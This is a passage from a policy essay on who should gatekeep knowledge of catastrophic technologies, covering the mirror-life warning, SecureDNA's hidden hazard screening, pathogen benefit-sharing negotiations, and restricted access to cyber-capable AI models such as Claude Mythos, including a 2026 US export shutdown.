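Many arguments for publication start with the gatekeeper's power. A gatekeeper can exaggerate a danger, and nobody outside can contradict the claim without seeing the file. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a related complaint about the study of existential risks, which are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They argued that the field's most influential approach, which owes a lot to Bostrom, rests on a moral outlook unrepresentative of most people's, neglects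 what professional risk assessors have learned, and recommends dangerous measures that are open to misuse. They wanted a more diverse field and democratic decisions about its policy proposals.

The curator of a catalogue has to make the same kind of judgement, deciding which harms are catastrophic and which are acceptable in return for a useful technology. A virologist has no special authority on that question. But this supports public control of the catalogue's criteria more than it supports publishing the contents, because citizens could decide what counts as a catastrophe without learning how zip rot works.

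Publication also exposes mistakes. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) found evident flaws in two assessments of whether physics experiments could cause a disaster. It also objected that the people in charge of the facilities were choosing the scientists who decided how much risk was acceptable. An outsider could make these criticisms because the physicists had published their reasoning. Similarly, the error about the botulinum toxin that supposedly had no antitoxin came to light only after other laboratories obtained the bacterium.

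The remaining argument is that more readers will find a defence sooner. They will, but the benefit levels off sooner than the risk does. Suppose each person who reads about zip rot has a 1 per cent chance of thinking of the wax and a 0.01 per cent chance of attacking a city with the powder. With 500 readers, there is about a 99 per cent chance that somebody thinks of the wax and a 5 per cent chance that somebody attacks. With 10,000 readers, somebody will almost certainly think of the wax, but the chance of an attack rises to 63 per cent. On these numbers, a gatekeeper who admitted 500 people would get nearly all the benefit.

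A supporter of publication can reply that the gatekeeper doesn't know which 500 readers to admit. If inventing the wax takes an unusual combination of skills, so that each reader has only a 0.01 per cent chance of thinking of it, 500 readers would probably miss it. The calculation also ignores that public knowledge of the wax discourages attacks. So the case for publishing is strongest when the defence is hard to think of and easy to install, and weakest when attackers can act before anyone has applied the wax.

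Even enthusiasts tend to stop short of publishing everything. One half-serious proposal was for a Journal of Dangerous Ideas, which would go further than the Journal of Controversial Ideas founded by the philosophers Francesca Minerva, Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer. The new journal would print ideas that might harm the world, on the theory that publication removes the element of surprise and gives defenders a head start. But its proposer suggested an initial screening to withhold the most dangerous ideas and send them to suitable authorities or experts. The proposer also admitted that this raises the question of who would oversee the screeners, and that the journal is probably a bad idea. Screening would give the journal a gatekeeper for the very entries that make a catalogue controversial, but without it the journal would help people who want to do mass harm and lack the skill to work out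 how.

### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024 a group of scientists publicly described a catastrophic technology that didn't exist yet, the mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural proteins are built almost entirely from left-handed parts, and natural DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators depend on molecules fitting together, so they might not recognise it, and it could spread through people, animals and plants. Chan and colleagues report that scientists have made mirror versions of proteins, nucleic acids and some cell machinery, but no mirror organism that can reproduce.

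Publishing a warning about mirror life did not by itself protect anyone, because a warning has to reach the people who can act on it. In 1992 researchers made both the natural and the mirror form of an enzyme, and two Purdue chemists, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, published a response. According to McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the two chemists predicted that escaped mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life, and told anyone hoping to make it to expect trouble from the public, politicians and their peers. Scientists became more interested in making it anyway, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave researchers $3 million to design, build and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells.

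The later warning, about mirror life, began privately. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who also helped create SecureDNA, studied the risk with money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Esvelt first described his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, over dinner in February 2022. He hoped Relman would tell him he had missed something, but Relman didn't. Open Philanthropy then brought researchers working on mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists (Zimmer, 2024). Relman has since said the group kept its early conversations quiet, partly to avoid being alarmist.

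The group published its warning about mirror life in *Science* on 12 December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. According to a press release from the research institute JCVI, there were 38 authors in nine countries. Some of them had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. The group asked funders to commit to not supporting research on mirror life and asked scientists to pause it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025).

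The scientists explained in the technical report why they had gone public, but they didn't claim that publicity is always the best response to a threat. They thought the people most likely to make mirror bacteria were well-meaning researchers, who had wanted to create mirror life for years and had support from funders. Unless somebody raised the alarm, those researchers would probably succeed eventually, and an accident could then do irreversible harm.

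They also thought the warning would be of little use to an attacker in the near term. Making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists and a large budget. Reckless or malicious people could hardly manage that alone, and the barrier could last much longer if legitimate scientists left certain key components undeveloped.

The group mainly withheld the warning itself, for almost three years after that dinner. It then published the name of the danger, much of the mechanism and a proposed defence, which was not to build the thing. Nobody has a working method, so there were no complete instructions to withhold. But to ask scientists not to develop certain components, the group had to say which components matter, and an attacker could use the same list as a plan. The group answers that knowing what to build is a long way from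 being able to build it.

The group still had gatekeepers, because a funder and the experts it invited decided when everyone else would learn of the danger. This is roughly the kind of arrangement that Cremer and Kemp object to. But with 38 authors from several fields, the decision was less exposed to the unilateralist's curse than one scientist's would have been.

### What happened after the warning

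Publication let people outside biology join the argument. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life*, describe a meeting of scientists, biosafety officers, ethicists and congressional staff near the US Capitol in October 2025. The same month, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, called the emerging scientific consensus a rare chance to prevent a global threat before it appears. Keeping the catalogue entry secret would have prevented both the meeting and the consensus.

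In July 2026 RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which aims to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating it. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) want the United States to commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. An international conference on mirror life followed in Singapore on 28 September, according to KZ24's Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

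It is hard to tell whether any of this has made mirror life less likely. In slides for the National Academies, some of the group said that few researchers were working towards mirror bacteria and that the bacteria were 15 to 30 years away by default, so there was little visible activity for the warning to stop. Some researchers did change course. Two scientists wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had been excited about developing mirror life until they learned how deadly it might be. But Kalra and colleagues still describe laws and treaties as things for policymakers to pursue, and Ireland (2026) writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention is proving harder than people might think.

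Critics say the warning was overblown. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, wants to separate that work from hypothetical organisms in the distant future. He told *Nature* that a mirror-image ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in cells, could greatly speed up drug discovery, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. *Mirror Life* recounts that Zhu compares a ban now to banning alternating current before electrification. If he is right, a public alarm can deprive patients of useful drugs, and speaking privately with a few laboratories would have done less harm.

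In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a RAND scientist replies that people who want to cause a catastrophe can't make mirror organisms unless legitimate organisations first make it possible, and that losing some beneficial research may be necessary. This is persuasive if the danger is as bad as the group fears, but nobody knows whether it is. McCarty and Moorhouse point out that the technical report uses words such as "may" and "possible" hundreds of times.

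Mirror life is about the strongest case for publication, because attackers can't use the information for at least a decade and the defence requires restraint from scientists and funders all over the world, including some who haven't started their careers. Few entries in a catalogue would be like this. If somebody could make zip rot next month and the defence were a wax that one firm could produce, publishing the mechanism would mostly help the attacker.

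The warning also led to calls for new gatekeepers. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and limiting work aimed at mirror life, among other measures. Someone would have to write the screening list and grant exceptions.

### Checking a list without reading it

SecureDNA, which checks DNA orders against a hidden list of hazards, is free and run by a Swiss foundation. Customers don't want to reveal their orders, which may be trade secrets, and the foundation doesn't want to give attackers a list of targets. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how to compare orders with the list while both are scrambled.

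The arithmetic also applies to ordinary words. Suppose a shop will print any word on a T-shirt except *kettle* and *umbrella*, which are on a secret list.

1. A public rule turns every word into a number. *Kettle* becomes 3, *umbrella* becomes 13 and *ladder* becomes 6.
2. A secret key, 7, scrambles the list. Each number is raised to the power of 7, and only the remainder after dividing by 23 is kept. For *kettle*, 3^7 is 2,187, which leaves 2. *Umbrella* leaves 9. A database stores 2 and 9 without ever receiving the words.
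3. No computer holds the whole key. One key server holds 5 and another holds 2. Together they can do the work of 7, because *x*^5 × *x*^2 = *x*^7.
4. A customer orders *kettle*. The shop's computer disguises the word by picking a random number, 4, and working out 3^4, which is 81 and leaves 12. It sends 12 to both key servers. They can't tell which word it came from, because *ladder* with a random number of 6 would also have given 12.
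5. One server works out 12^5, which leaves 18, and the other works out 12^2, which leaves 6. The shop's computer multiplies 18 by 6 to get 108, which leaves 16.
6. The shop's computer removes the disguise by working out 16^3, which is 4,096 and leaves 2. (Cubing undoes the fourth power here because powers of these numbers repeat every eleven steps, and 4 × 3 is one more than eleven.)
7. The shop's computer sends 2 to the database, which finds it and reports a match. *Ladder* would have come out as 3, which isn't in the database, so the shop would have printed it.

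The curator scrambles the list the same way, with the key servers' help, so she doesn't need to know the key either.

| Who | What they handle | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and shop | The word *kettle* | That *kettle* is on the list |
| Each key server | The number 12 | Nothing about the word or the list |
| Database | The scrambled list (2 and 9) and the query (2) | That an entry matched, but not which word it stands for |
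| Curator | The words *kettle* and *umbrella* | The whole list |

The real system uses numbers far too large for anyone to try one by one, and checks every short overlapping piece of an order. In Baum and colleagues' example, any three of five key servers can process a query, but two alone reveal nothing about the key. The servers keep replacing their shares of the key, so a thief would have to compromise three of them between changes. They also limit how many queries anyone can make, because otherwise a customer could work through the dictionary and rebuild the list from the refusals.

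Baum and colleagues tested the system on about 67 million base pairs (letters) of DNA that firms in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have denied about 0.4 per cent of the genes, and every denied gene was closely related to a hazard on the list. Those were good results, but all the hazards in the database were public, and nobody has shown that a hidden list would be equally accurate.

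### Why somebody still has to decide

Baum and colleagues write that, by design, nobody knows the whole list in plain text. Scientists who discover a threat could add it without telling the people who run the database or learning what others had added. But each scientist knows her own entry, and the plan for hazards that aren't yet public includes "a single approved curator" who learns what those hazards are.

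*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) identifies the SecureDNA Foundation as the single root of trust, so every other part of the system relies on it. The foundation issues the certificates that others need to take part. In the prototype that Baum and colleagues describe, SecureDNA also operated the key servers, so splitting the key protected the list from hackers more than from the foundation.

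Sherman and colleagues found a weakness in how the system's computers identify one another, which a later version fixed. They also learned that the SecureDNA team didn't think it very important to keep the list secret, partly because most known hazards are already in public documents. That is reasonable for today's list, but most entries in a catalogue of future technologies wouldn't be widely known.

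A hidden entry can also block a legitimate order. In SecureDNA, a researcher can ask her institution's biosafety officer, whose authority comes from the foundation through a national biosafety agency, to sign an exemption. This works well for a known virus because the officer can look up the danger and check whether the laboratory is equipped for it. If the entry is secret, the officer doesn't know what she is exempting the researcher from. She could approve everyone she trusts or refuse everyone, but she couldn't weigh the risk, so someone who has read the entry has to consider the request.

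The list still greatly reduces the number of readers. Suppose one curator and three people who consider requests for exceptions each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking an entry. The chance of at least one leak would be about 4 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a hundred readers.

Critics can object that outsiders cannot correct a list they cannot read. A curator could add a harmless item by mistake, or a competitor's product on purpose, and outsiders would see only the refusals. Defenders could answer that refused customers would complain and that a pattern of odd refusals would attract attention.

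Decoys weaken that answer. An early design page from SecureDNA proposes adding plausible but harmless entries to the list, so that an attacker who finds a match learns little and a blocked researcher learns only that someone considers her virus a possible risk. A curator could then pass off any bad entry as a decoy. The exceptions panel would therefore need the right to see which entries are decoys, and to remove entries as well as waive them.

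The method's largest limitation is that it depends on exact matches. A computer can compare two DNA sequences letter by letter, but a mechanism can be described in so many ways that two descriptions of zip rot might not share a sentence. SecureDNA partly solves this problem for DNA by adding predicted variants of some sequences, but nobody can list every possible description of a mechanism.

Defenders also need more than yes-or-no answers. A screening list could stop a factory from unknowingly making the zip-rot powder, but it couldn't help a chemist invent a better wax. A trusted research environment could test the waxes she already had. If they all failed, she would probably need to know about the crystal, and somebody would have to decide whether to tell her.

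## Do restrictions hurt defenders in poorer countries more than attackers?

Suppose the chemist who needs to know about the crystal works in Accra, Ghana. Every additional reader could leak the entry, and a leak from her laboratory would endanger people everywhere. But somebody might release the powder in Accra first, and if nobody there has read the entry, the city could spend weeks working out why its zips have jammed. Refusing her access would slightly reduce the chance of a leak, but it would also make a disaster in Accra slightly worse.

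Critics of restrictions think they hurt defenders more than attackers, because capable attackers will work out the mechanism anyway and exclusion mostly weakens people who have few other defences. Gatekeepers can reply that most would-be attackers couldn't work it out themselves, and that a leak would probably do the most damage in the places least able to respond.

### What one more reader costs

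If each of *n* readers independently has a chance *p* of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1 per cent, that is 2.0 per cent for 20 readers, 18.1 per cent for 200 and 86.5 per cent for 2,000. Nobody has measured *p*, so these figures are only illustrative. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because readers in the same laboratory share computers and a single break-in could expose all of them. The first reader at a new laboratory therefore adds more risk than a second reader at one that already has access, which gives a gatekeeper a reason to keep choosing institutions it already knows.

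The formula also shows when one more defender is worth the risk. With *n* readers, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Admitting one more lowers it to (1 − *p*)^(*n* + 1), so she adds *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* to the risk of a leak. Let *L* be the average harm from a leak, *q* the chance that the danger strikes where she works, and *S* the harm she could prevent only if she had read the entry. The gatekeeper should admit her if *qS* is greater than *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* × *L*.

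Suppose 200 people have already read about zip rot, each reader has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it, and a leak would do $1 billion of harm on average. Admitting the chemist raises the chance of a leak by about 0.082 percentage points, which adds about $820,000 of expected harm. If there is a 1 in 200 chance of an attack on Accra, and her knowledge would prevent $300 million of damage there, the expected benefit is $1.5 million, so she should be admitted.

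The answer is sensitive to the details:

- If her laboratory's security is poor and she has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, admitting her costs $8.2 million and the gatekeeper should refuse.
- If the gatekeeper could send her the wax without explaining it, and the wax alone would prevent nine-tenths of the damage, reading the entry is worth only $150,000 and the gatekeeper should send the wax.
- If 2,000 people have already read the entry, admitting her costs only about $135,000, because the secret has probably leaked already. A gatekeeper that has let in 2,000 people from rich countries can hardly cite the risk of leaks when it refuses the next applicant from a poor one.

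Measuring damage in money also makes harm in poorer countries count for less, since buildings and wages are worth less in Accra than in Boston. A gatekeeper that wanted to treat people equally would count lives or livelihoods instead.

*q* is also not fixed, because attackers choose their targets. The International Monetary Fund has warned that attackers may seek out regions with weaker defences and that emerging and developing economies may be disproportionately exposed, according to Republic World's *IMF Warns AI-Driven Cyber Threats Could Destabilise Global Financial Markets*. If attackers can tell which countries a gatekeeper has excluded, excluding a country makes an attack on it more likely.

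### Indonesia's bird flu samples

Poorer countries also have things that gatekeepers need. A new disease often appears first in a country with few laboratories, and scientists elsewhere can't prepare for it without samples. Indonesia used access to its samples as leverage years before the dispute over the H5N1 papers.

Late in 2006 Indonesia, which H5N1 had hit hard, stopped sending samples of the virus to WHO. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had supplied. WHO also acknowledged attempts to patent modified versions of shared samples without the consent of the countries they came from, according to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*. Indonesia complained that companies in rich countries got the samples free and then patented products that the suppliers couldn't afford.

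The refusal lasted for most of 2007. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* calls it "distressing and potentially dangerous", because WHO's laboratories needed fresh samples to notice if the virus was becoming more contagious. Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer from such a change. Some sharing resumed that September, but by then Indonesia had won the support of many developing countries and forced WHO's members to negotiate. They agreed to stockpile H5N1 vaccine, but had still not agreed on a new system for sharing viruses when the 2009 flu pandemic raised the same worries about who would get vaccines, as *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* recounts.

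In 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which put the bargain into contracts. Countries are expected to share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic with WHO's network of laboratories. A vaccine maker that wants those viruses must sign an agreement with WHO and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10 per cent of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic, or reserving that much for WHO at an affordable price. The companies that use the network together also pay WHO half the network's running costs each year.

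The framework answered Indonesia's complaint better than a promise of goodwill would have, because WHO signs contracts with companies before an emergency begins. But no flu pandemic has yet tested whether companies would hand over the promised doses while their own governments were demanding them. The contracts also apply to physical samples, so a company that worked only from a published genetic sequence might never have to sign one.

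That second weakness matters for a catalogue, which holds only information. A country can refuse to send a pathogen sample, but it can't take back a description of a new danger once it has given it to a gatekeeper. Even a sample gives leverage only while nobody else has one. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, Brazil's laws on sharing biological material held up access to Zika virus samples in 2016, until the virus reached Puerto Rico and American researchers could get samples there. A poorer country that wanted something in return for contributing an entry would have to agree the terms before describing the danger.

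### The talks over the next pandemic

WHO's members are trying to extend the flu bargain to other pathogens. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left out the most disputed part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries can't sign the agreement until they finish the annex. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* explains that developed countries pressed for rapid sharing, in some versions letting users stay anonymous, and resisted making users sign enforceable contracts. Developing countries objected that they would give up their data with no guarantee of getting any resulting vaccines.

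More than 80 states proposed draft contracts in December 2025. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the EU and other industrialised countries answered that full obligations from the earliest stages could slow research, burden small companies and tempt people to bypass the system. In May 2026 the Assembly gave the negotiators another year.

By July there were two rival proposals. The Africa Group's "federated" model would leave samples and raw data with the countries that supplied them, and users would apply for access through national or regional institutions. The EU's "hybrid" model would link existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. Both would give each sample a permanent identifier so that a country could trace what happened to it.

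The African model would work much like a trusted research environment, since the data stay where they are and users accept conditions. It is meant to secure a return for the supplier, but the same controls could also keep dangerous data from attackers. This suggests that some poorer countries might accept controls on pathogen data if they helped run them.

At the ninth round of talks, in November, Algeria said for the Africa Group that nobody would trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Indonesia, speaking for a coalition called the Group for Equity, objected to any country having to rely on charity in the next pandemic. The round ended on 13 November without a final text, although the co-chairs spoke of significant progress. *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de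 l'OMS sur les pandémies* (Boursorama, 2026) lists three more rounds between January and March and a deadline at the Assembly in May 2027.

Even the scope is unsettled. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing the term "pathogens with pandemic potential", and that a note in the draft left open whether to exclude flu viruses. Countries that have argued this long over what they get for sharing a virus will probably also ask what they get for helping with a catalogue.

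### Who got into the restricted AI programmes

The restricted AI programmes of 2026 give a rough idea of whom a gatekeeper picks when it is in a hurry. AIEONME, a foundation that publishes policy papers, counted no partners from the Global South among the 12 that Anthropic named when it launched Project Glasswing. Anthropic's list confirms this, since one of the 12 is Anthropic itself and the other 11 are American organisations.

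AIEONME's *Claude Mythos* also claims that none of the 40 or so other organisations with early access came from Latin America, Africa or the parts of Asia not allied with the United States. That may well be true, but Anthropic's announcement didn't name these organisations, so readers can't use it to check the claim.

The count is also out of date, because Anthropic expanded the programme in June. It again named no countries, but the *Financial Times* reported a list of 14, which Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* reproduced. India is the only country on the list that isn't high-income, and none are in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic said the new partners were based in more than 15 countries, so at least two are missing, though those could be the United States and Britain. The reported Indian recipients were the technology companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy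 Services and the government's cyber response team, CERT-In. Anthropic hasn't confirmed these recipients, according to NDTV's *India Among 15 Countries Granted Access To Anthropic's Powerful 'Mythos' AI* (2026).

AIEONME's *The Glasswing Trilogy* similarly claims that OpenAI's announcements about cyber access named nobody from Latin America, Africa or elsewhere in the Global South. OpenAI's later announcements fit the pattern. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names NATO, the EU's agency, the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a ministry in Ukraine, a middle-income country but also a war zone of great interest to NATO. Still, some 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approved access by September, and OpenAI has named only a small fraction of them. Companies tend to announce the partners they are proud of, so the names may understate how many defenders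 in poorer countries got access.

The harm to excluded defenders is hard to measure. AIEONME reports that Wiz, a security company, estimated that similar abilities would reach freely downloadable models 12 to 18 months after Mythos appeared. If so, the restriction kept the tool from both attackers and excluded defenders for that period. When it becomes available to everyone, attackers can start using it at once, while the excluded defenders will have had no practice with it.

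But those defenders might have done even worse if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, since an attacker with a new tool can usually move faster than an understaffed hospital can. Defenders in poorer countries also benefit whenever a partner fixes software they use. So there is much better evidence that Anthropic admitted too few defenders than that it should have admitted everybody.

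Some critics think attackers lost little from the restriction. AISLE, another security company, tried eight smaller, openly available models on one of the best-known flaws Mythos had found, and all eight detected it. But this is not strong evidence that the restriction was pointless, because a flaw is much easier to detect once someone has shown where to look.

Commentators from the countries left out mostly haven't asked for open publication. In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian digital business expert, asked for early warning, a role in evaluating models, limited testing partnerships, and exercises in sectors such as finance and energy. He also wants countries in the South to pool what they know about their weaknesses. AIEONME mainly asked for seats in international AI safety bodies, more money for defence, and rules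 specific to restricted models. A gatekeeper could grant much of this without letting anyone read the most dangerous material.

### Conditions that look neutral

Security standards can keep poorer countries out without any rule against them. Anthropic's security requirements for Glasswing partners are reasonable, since the chemist with bad security was ten times as harmful to admit. But according to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), 77 per cent of the emerging and developing economies whose financial sectors face the highest risks have weak cybersecurity capacity, compared with 12 per cent of high-income countries. The comparison favours high-income countries because it sets all of them against only the riskiest poorer ones. Even so, a strict security test will tend to exclude the places that most need help.

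Payward, the parent company of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, is the kind of organisation that gets past a gatekeeper easily. When it joined Glasswing, it already had years of security certifications, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws, and separate teams for attacking and defending its own systems. A water company in a small country may have one person who handles both security and routine IT support. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on giving cyber defenders better access to AI, treats "low-maturity critical actors" as a separate category. This is a sensible start, because a gatekeeper that ranks everyone on one scale will always put them last.

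A country's population also matters. Ghana has about 35 million people, so an attack that shut down its entire power grid would affect far fewer people than the 100 million Anthropic estimated for most of its new partners. Anthropic didn't describe that figure as a minimum, but ranking applicants by the number of people at risk puts small countries behind large ones regardless of need.

Affiliation requirements exclude people less obviously. When a university has to vouch for each applicant, a good scientist can't apply if her university has no ethics committee or has never signed such an agreement, however honest she is.

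Cost is another obstacle. AIEONME gives the price of Mythos Preview as $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. A scan that read a billion tokens and wrote 100 million would cost $37,500, the same in Accra as in New York. Subsidies help. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to defenders of essential services, in what its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* calls a global initiative. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) explains that the money is credit on OpenAI's own products, and that the company was starting in the United States and meant to reach partner countries within weeks.

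A local supplier can remove some obstacles. In October Cassava Technologies (2026) became an authorised reseller of Anthropic's Claude models in Africa, though its announcement doesn't mention Mythos. Whoever gets access still needs people to check the flaws and install the repairs. Without them, a free scan could leave a hospital with a long list of weaknesses it can't fix.

### Four remedies

**Regional centres** would cut the number of readers while covering more places. If each of Africa's 54 countries had four readers, and each reader had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 19 per cent. Five regional centres with four readers each would reduce it to about 2 per cent. But the host country gets most of the benefit, and its neighbours may not trust it to warn them in time. Rotating the staff and writing the duty to warn into a treaty would help.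 A regional body wouldn't guarantee fast access either, since the EU's agency had to wait months for Mythos.

**Defence-only versions** let people use dangerous knowledge without learning it. Anthropic's tool for scanning code without prompting the model is one example, and a service that tested the chemist's waxes would be another. These work well for questions their designers expected, but less well for a defender whose problem is local, such as a wax that melts in Accra's heat. They also leave her dependent on a supplier that can withdraw the service.

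**Funded secure facilities** address the security objection. Suppose ten chemists in ten cities are each in the position of the one in Accra, with laboratories too insecure to qualify. If a shared facility cut each chemist's chance of a leak to 0.1 per cent, their knowledge would be worth $15 million and the expected harm from the added leak risk would be about $8 million. The facility would then be worth building if it cost less than about $7 million. This leaves out the chance that one break-in at the shared facility exposes everything the ten have read. OpenAI's subsidies pay for products, training and support, which are useful but won't make an insecure laboratory secure.

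When it works, sharing a countermeasure without the catalogue entry is the least expensive way to help defenders who can't read the entry. Poland's cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software and reported them to the company. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen. Network operators in any country can install the fixes without access to the models. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, which can briefly increase the risk to understaffed organisations, since they are often slow to install it.

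A vaccine is harder to share than a software fix, because every dose costs money. Indonesia complained that a vaccine would exist but Indonesians wouldn't get it. So a gatekeeper that offers a country the defence instead of the entry should have to make a binding promise to supply it, as vaccine makers do under the flu framework.

These remedies work best together, with a different rule for each layer of an entry:

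| Layer | Who gets it | What it lets the defender in Accra do |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Everyone, free or at a price fixed in advance | Wax the zips and test for the powder |
| Name | One official in each country | Watch for the powder and ask for a budget |
| Mechanism | A few scientists at each regional centre | Get help adapting the wax to local conditions |
| Method | One or two laboratories | Nothing she needs |

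The name can go to far more people than the mechanism because a leaked name would do less harm. Suppose a leaked name would do $20 million of harm on average, and a leaked mechanism $1 billion. The expected harm from telling one official in each of the UN's 193 member states would be about $3.5 million for the name and $176 million for the mechanism. Some names would be nearly as dangerous as the mechanism, and those would have to stay at the regional centres.

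The rules should change on the day the powder appears in Accra. By then the attacker has the recipe, and anyone in the city can scrape a sample off a coat, so hiding the mechanism from the city's chemists protects very little. A gatekeeper could promise in advance to release the mechanism to them within a day of a positive test strip. It would have to vet at least one chemist in every country beforehand, but vetting adds no leak risk until the chemist is given something to read. A false alarm would add one unnecessary reader, at a cost of about $820,000 in the earlier example.

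## Do gatekeepers favour their own country or the largest firms?

A gatekeeper could turn away the chemist in Accra for reasons unrelated to leaks. It might care more about zips in its own country than in hers, or a wax manufacturer might have helped to write the admission rules. Either refusal would look to her like one meant to prevent leaks.

Her knowledge of zip rot was expected to prevent $1.5 million of damage, and admitting her added about $820,000 of expected harm, so the gatekeeper should have let her in. If it refuses, it may be acting out of caution because it thinks she is more likely to leak than the other readers, and a chance above about 0.18 per cent would justify keeping her out. It may also be favouring its own country by counting damage in Accra at less than about 55 per cent of the same damage at home.

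Governments often have a sound security reason to favour readers from their own country. They can prosecute a leaker at home but often can't do so abroad, so foreign readers may be riskier. A government can even defend favouring its own national interest, since its citizens elected it to protect them. But then it should admit that this is its reason, or it will fail Buchanan and Keohane's test of integrity.

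### The shutdown of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used nationality as one criterion for deciding who could use two AI models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting, but not requiring, developers to show the government their most advanced models before release.

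On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes a copy seen by Bloomberg. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited export-control law but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

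The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. Everyone else still needed a licence, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

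A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

| Date (2026) | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Listed US institutions |
| 1 July | The public | US organisations approved on 26 June |
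| September | The public | Also ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

### Who kept foreigners out after the ban

Reports from early July differ on whether the restrictions on Mythos 5 had ended. According to the 30 June letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a licence was "no longer required" for either model. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that Mythos 5 was still limited to the approved US organisations. NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5* described the position of foreign users, including the European Commission, as undefined.

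These reports are compatible, because a company can withhold a model that the law allows it to share. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was coordinating with the government about its other partners, at home and abroad. So from July the legal ban was gone, and Anthropic itself was withholding the model from foreigners.

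Anthropic probably didn't feel free to do otherwise. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and that he said he could reimpose them. Anthropic had just lost its two best models for 18 days, so it had good reason to ask before letting a foreign government back in. Neither its post nor the reported wording of the letters shows whether any official told it to wait.

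ENISA waited until September for access, though not only because of the ban. The UK's AI institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos. It didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By November the company in Jaipur said it had Mythos 5.2, so nationality alone no longer kept applicants out.

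### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

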